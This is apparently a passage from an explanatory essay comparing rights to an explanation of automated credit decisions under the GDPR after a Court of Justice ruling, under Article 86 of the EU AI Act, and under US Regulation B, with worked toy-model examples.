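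Those two demands can conflict, and the Court reconciled them by looking at the purpose of the right. The GDPR lets people give their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do properly without understanding the reasons. So the company must explain "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. A complex formula or a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this requirement, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. The complexity of a model also doesn't excuse a company from explaining it.

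CK must be able to understand which of her personal data the company used. The Court's press release, *Automated credit assessment* (2025), adds "and how they have been used", which isn't in the corresponding paragraph of the judgment. The press release isn't binding, but a duty to explain the procedure and principles requires much the same explanation.

The Court in effect asks for user-centred completeness, meaning that the explanation must tell the person enough to contest the decision. It is stricter about soundness, because the explanation must describe what the company actually did. If the Vienna court finds that CK's real assessment differed from the result she was given, Dun & Bradstreet must explain the difference.

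### Would a counterfactual be enough?

The Court suggested that the Vienna court could accept an explanation that tells CK how far different personal data would have changed the result. The bank could tell the refused applicant that one fewer loan would have added two points to her score, and that another 10,000 of income or one fewer missed payment would each have added one. Anyone who knows that the model is linear could work out the whole formula from these figures and her score. In a neural network, the effect of one change can depend on the others, so a similar list would cover only the changes it names.

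It is more doubtful whether the bank's two-sentence letter is enough. It says only that repaying one loan would have led to approval, not that the bank also used her income and missed payments, and the Court wants people to understand which of their data were used. If the model had also used her sex, the letter would have hidden this, much as the bail rules hid race. It seems safer to read the suggestion as requiring an account of every kind of personal data in the model, though the Court left the decision to the Vienna court.

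The judgment doesn't require anyone to test whether people understand the explanation. A judge may find a counterfactual clear even though applicants mistake it for a list of the most important factors, as most of Xuan and colleagues' interviewees did.

### Trade secrets and readers with different access

The Court of Justice held that if a company believes the information it owes someone contains trade secrets or other people's personal data, it must give the disputed material to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests and decides how much the person may see. Austrian law had excluded access, as a rule, whenever it would compromise a trade secret. The Court found this incompatible with the GDPR because the authority or court must weigh the interests in each case.

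Different readers can therefore receive different amounts of information about the same decision, which is sensible. CK might get a page in plain language, while a judge sees the confidential details.

The ruling doesn't oblige every company to file its model with an authority. The duty to hand over secrets covers only information the person would otherwise be entitled to, and the Court says this doesn't necessarily include the full algorithm. A company could therefore argue that it never has to hand over its formula under this duty. Data protection authorities have a separate power to demand all the information they need for their work, so they can obtain the formula, but only if they ask for it.

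### Should people get the formula as well?

Even if the formula means nothing to CK, she could show it to a consumer group or a statistician, who could use it to check the company's account and perhaps write a clearer one. In the toy model, the formula would let anyone confirm within a minute that repaying a loan would have reversed the refusal and that age played no part. Without it, the applicant has to trust the bank, and CK had a particular reason not to trust Dun & Bradstreet. This is essentially why the Vienna court thought she needed everything on the expert's list.

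The ruling prevents a company from sending only a formula. A company can still add one to a readable explanation, and a court can still order disclosure after weighing the interests. If the formula alone were enough, a bank could send the applicant a printout of its model and leave her to find an expert. The ruling instead requires the company to simplify the explanation itself. It also lets a court check the explanation without making the model public, by appointing an expert to compare the two. For a neural network, that expert would usually learn more by running the model on altered data than by reading the formula.

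This reply supports simplified explanations but does less to help people check them. The Vienna court had asked directly whether an explanation must contain enough for the person to determine whether it is accurate, and the Court of Justice didn't include such a requirement in its answer. It pointed out that another part of the same article lets people check their personal data. The refused applicant can therefore find out whether the bank recorded three loans, but not whether she was refused because of them.

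She depends on a court or an authority for that, and getting one to act can take a long time. The ruling in CK's case came more than five years after an Austrian court had first found in her favour, and the Vienna court still had to apply it. Few people would pursue a case for that long over a €10 phone contract. Authorities could answer much of the objection by routinely testing companies' explanations against their models, but the ruling doesn't require them to.

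### The AI Act's right to an explanation

The EU's AI Act creates a second right, in *Article 86* on the European Commission's AI Act Service Desk. A person can ask an organisation for "clear and meaningful explanations" of an AI system's role in a decision and the main elements of that decision. The right applies when the organisation bases the decision on the output of certain "high-risk" AI systems listed in Annex III of the Act. The decision must also have legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights.

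Credit assessment is on the list, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). But Article 86 applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide the same right. The GDPR right that CK used mainly concerns solely automated decisions, so Article 86 should matter most when an employee decides with the help of a score.

The phrase "main elements" in Article 86 suggests a selective explanation, and it refers to elements of the decision, not the model. Suppose a loan officer sees the applicant's score of −1, considers her employment history and refuses the loan. The bank could say that the score mattered most and that her short time in her job also counted against her. That explanation arguably fits the wording of Article 86, but she wouldn't learn from it what produced the score.

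*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), by the European consumer federation BEUC, argues for a more demanding interpretation of Article 86. BEUC points out that Article 86 and the GDPR both use the word "meaningful", and that the Court defined the GDPR right by its purpose. It concludes that an explanation under Article 86 should help people recognise breaches of the AI Act, such as biased data or a lack of human oversight, and complain about them.

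The argument is persuasive when applied to the reasons for a decision. But an explanation of one refusal seems unlikely to reveal biased training data unless the company already knew about the bias and admitted it. An authority with access to the data would have a better chance of finding the bias. BEUC is proposing what official guidelines should say, so its interpretation isn't settled law.

### When Article 86 applies

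Before the AI Act was amended, artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 86* gave the starting date as 2 August 2026. In July 2026, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) postponed the main rules for Annex III systems, in Sections 1 to 3 of Chapter III, to 2 December 2027. It gave no new date for Article 86, which is in Chapter IX. The Future of Privacy Forum's *EU AI Act Implementation Timeline* (2026) confirms that provisions without a date of their own keep the general starting date. Going by the text, Article 86 has therefore applied since 2 August 2026.

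In practice, it may apply to almost nothing yet, because the rules that classify systems as high-risk are among those postponed. A bank could argue that its credit model doesn't legally count as high-risk until December 2027.

An amended rule on older systems is a bigger obstacle. If a high-risk system is already on the market when the postponed rules start, the Act applies to its operators only if its design changes significantly after that date. Every credit model in use today falls into this group. Taken literally, the rule means that someone refused credit because of such a model's score gets no explanation under Article 86 until the model is significantly redesigned, which might never happen. Systems intended for public authorities have a separate deadline of 2 August 2030.

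This is an interpretation of how the provisions fit together, and a court could read them differently. The European Union's amending regulation doesn't mention Article 86, and the AI Act Service Desk shows the article's current text without a starting date.

Enforcement is also incomplete. People can complain to market surveillance authorities, the national bodies that supervise AI systems under the Act. But in mid-2026, several member states had not yet appointed all the authorities they needed, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*.

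### Up to about four reasons in the United States

US law requires lenders to give reasons for refusing credit, or to tell applicants that they have a right to the reasons. Regulation B, which contains the detailed rules, requires the lender's statement to be specific and give the principal reasons. A lender can't just say that the applicant failed to reach a qualifying score.

As of August 2026, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's official commentary on these notices, *Comment for 1002.9*, sets no fixed number of reasons but advises that more than four are "not likely to be helpful". It also says a lender using a scoring system may not leave out any principal reason. This works well if a few factors explain most refusals, but if a model spread a refusal evenly over 40 features, four reasons would account for only a tenth of it.

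The reasons must accurately describe factors the lender scored, even if applicants can't see why those factors matter. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". This requirement for soundness is strong because it stops a lender from replacing a strange reason with a more plausible one.

But lenders don't have to explain how or why a factor counted against someone. They may write "length of residence" instead of "too short a period of residence". An applicant who reads the shorter version has to guess whether her stay was too short or too long, and she doesn't learn how much longer she would have needed to stay at her address.

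Lenders also have some choice over which reasons count as principal. One method in the commentary compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average for all applicants. Another compares them with the average for applicants who only just passed. Suppose the toy bank's averages were:

| Factor | Refused applicant's points | Average, all applicants | Average, applicants who just passed |
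| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Income | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Open loans | −6 | −2 | −6 |
| Missed payments | −2 | 0 | −3 |

Compared with all applicants, she falls furthest short on loans (by 4 points), then missed payments (2) and income (1). Compared with those who just passed, she falls short only on income. A letter could therefore name either loans or income as the main reason and still follow an approved method. These methods are feature attributions with different baselines, and the choice of baseline can change the main reason, just as it can change the attributions in Integrated Gradients. Retraining the model can also change the main reason when features are correlated.

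### What each rule demands and who can check it

| | GDPR, after the ruling | Article 86 | US credit rules |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Must cover | Which personal data were used and how, in enough detail to contest the decision | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Every principal reason |
| Can leave out | The formula and individual steps | Possibly how the model produced its output | Minor factors, and how or why a factor counted |
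| Who can check it against the model | Data protection authority or court | Market surveillance authority | Federal enforcement agency |

The US rules require a limited form of model-centred completeness, because the notice must cover the main factors in the score whether or not the applicant can use the list. An official with access to the model can check this fairly easily once the lender has chosen a method for identifying those factors. Both EU rights are closer to user-centred completeness, which is harder to check because someone has to judge what the person needed and whether she could understand it. None of the three rules guarantees that the applicant can check the explanation herself.

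For a simple model, one letter could probably satisfy both the GDPR and the US rules. The toy bank could write, "We refused your application mainly because of your three open loans and two missed payments. We also considered your income. We would have approved you if you had one fewer loan, one fewer missed payment, or 10,000 more in income." An authority could check the last sentence by running the model three times, and look for omissions by changing the other details in the applicant's record.
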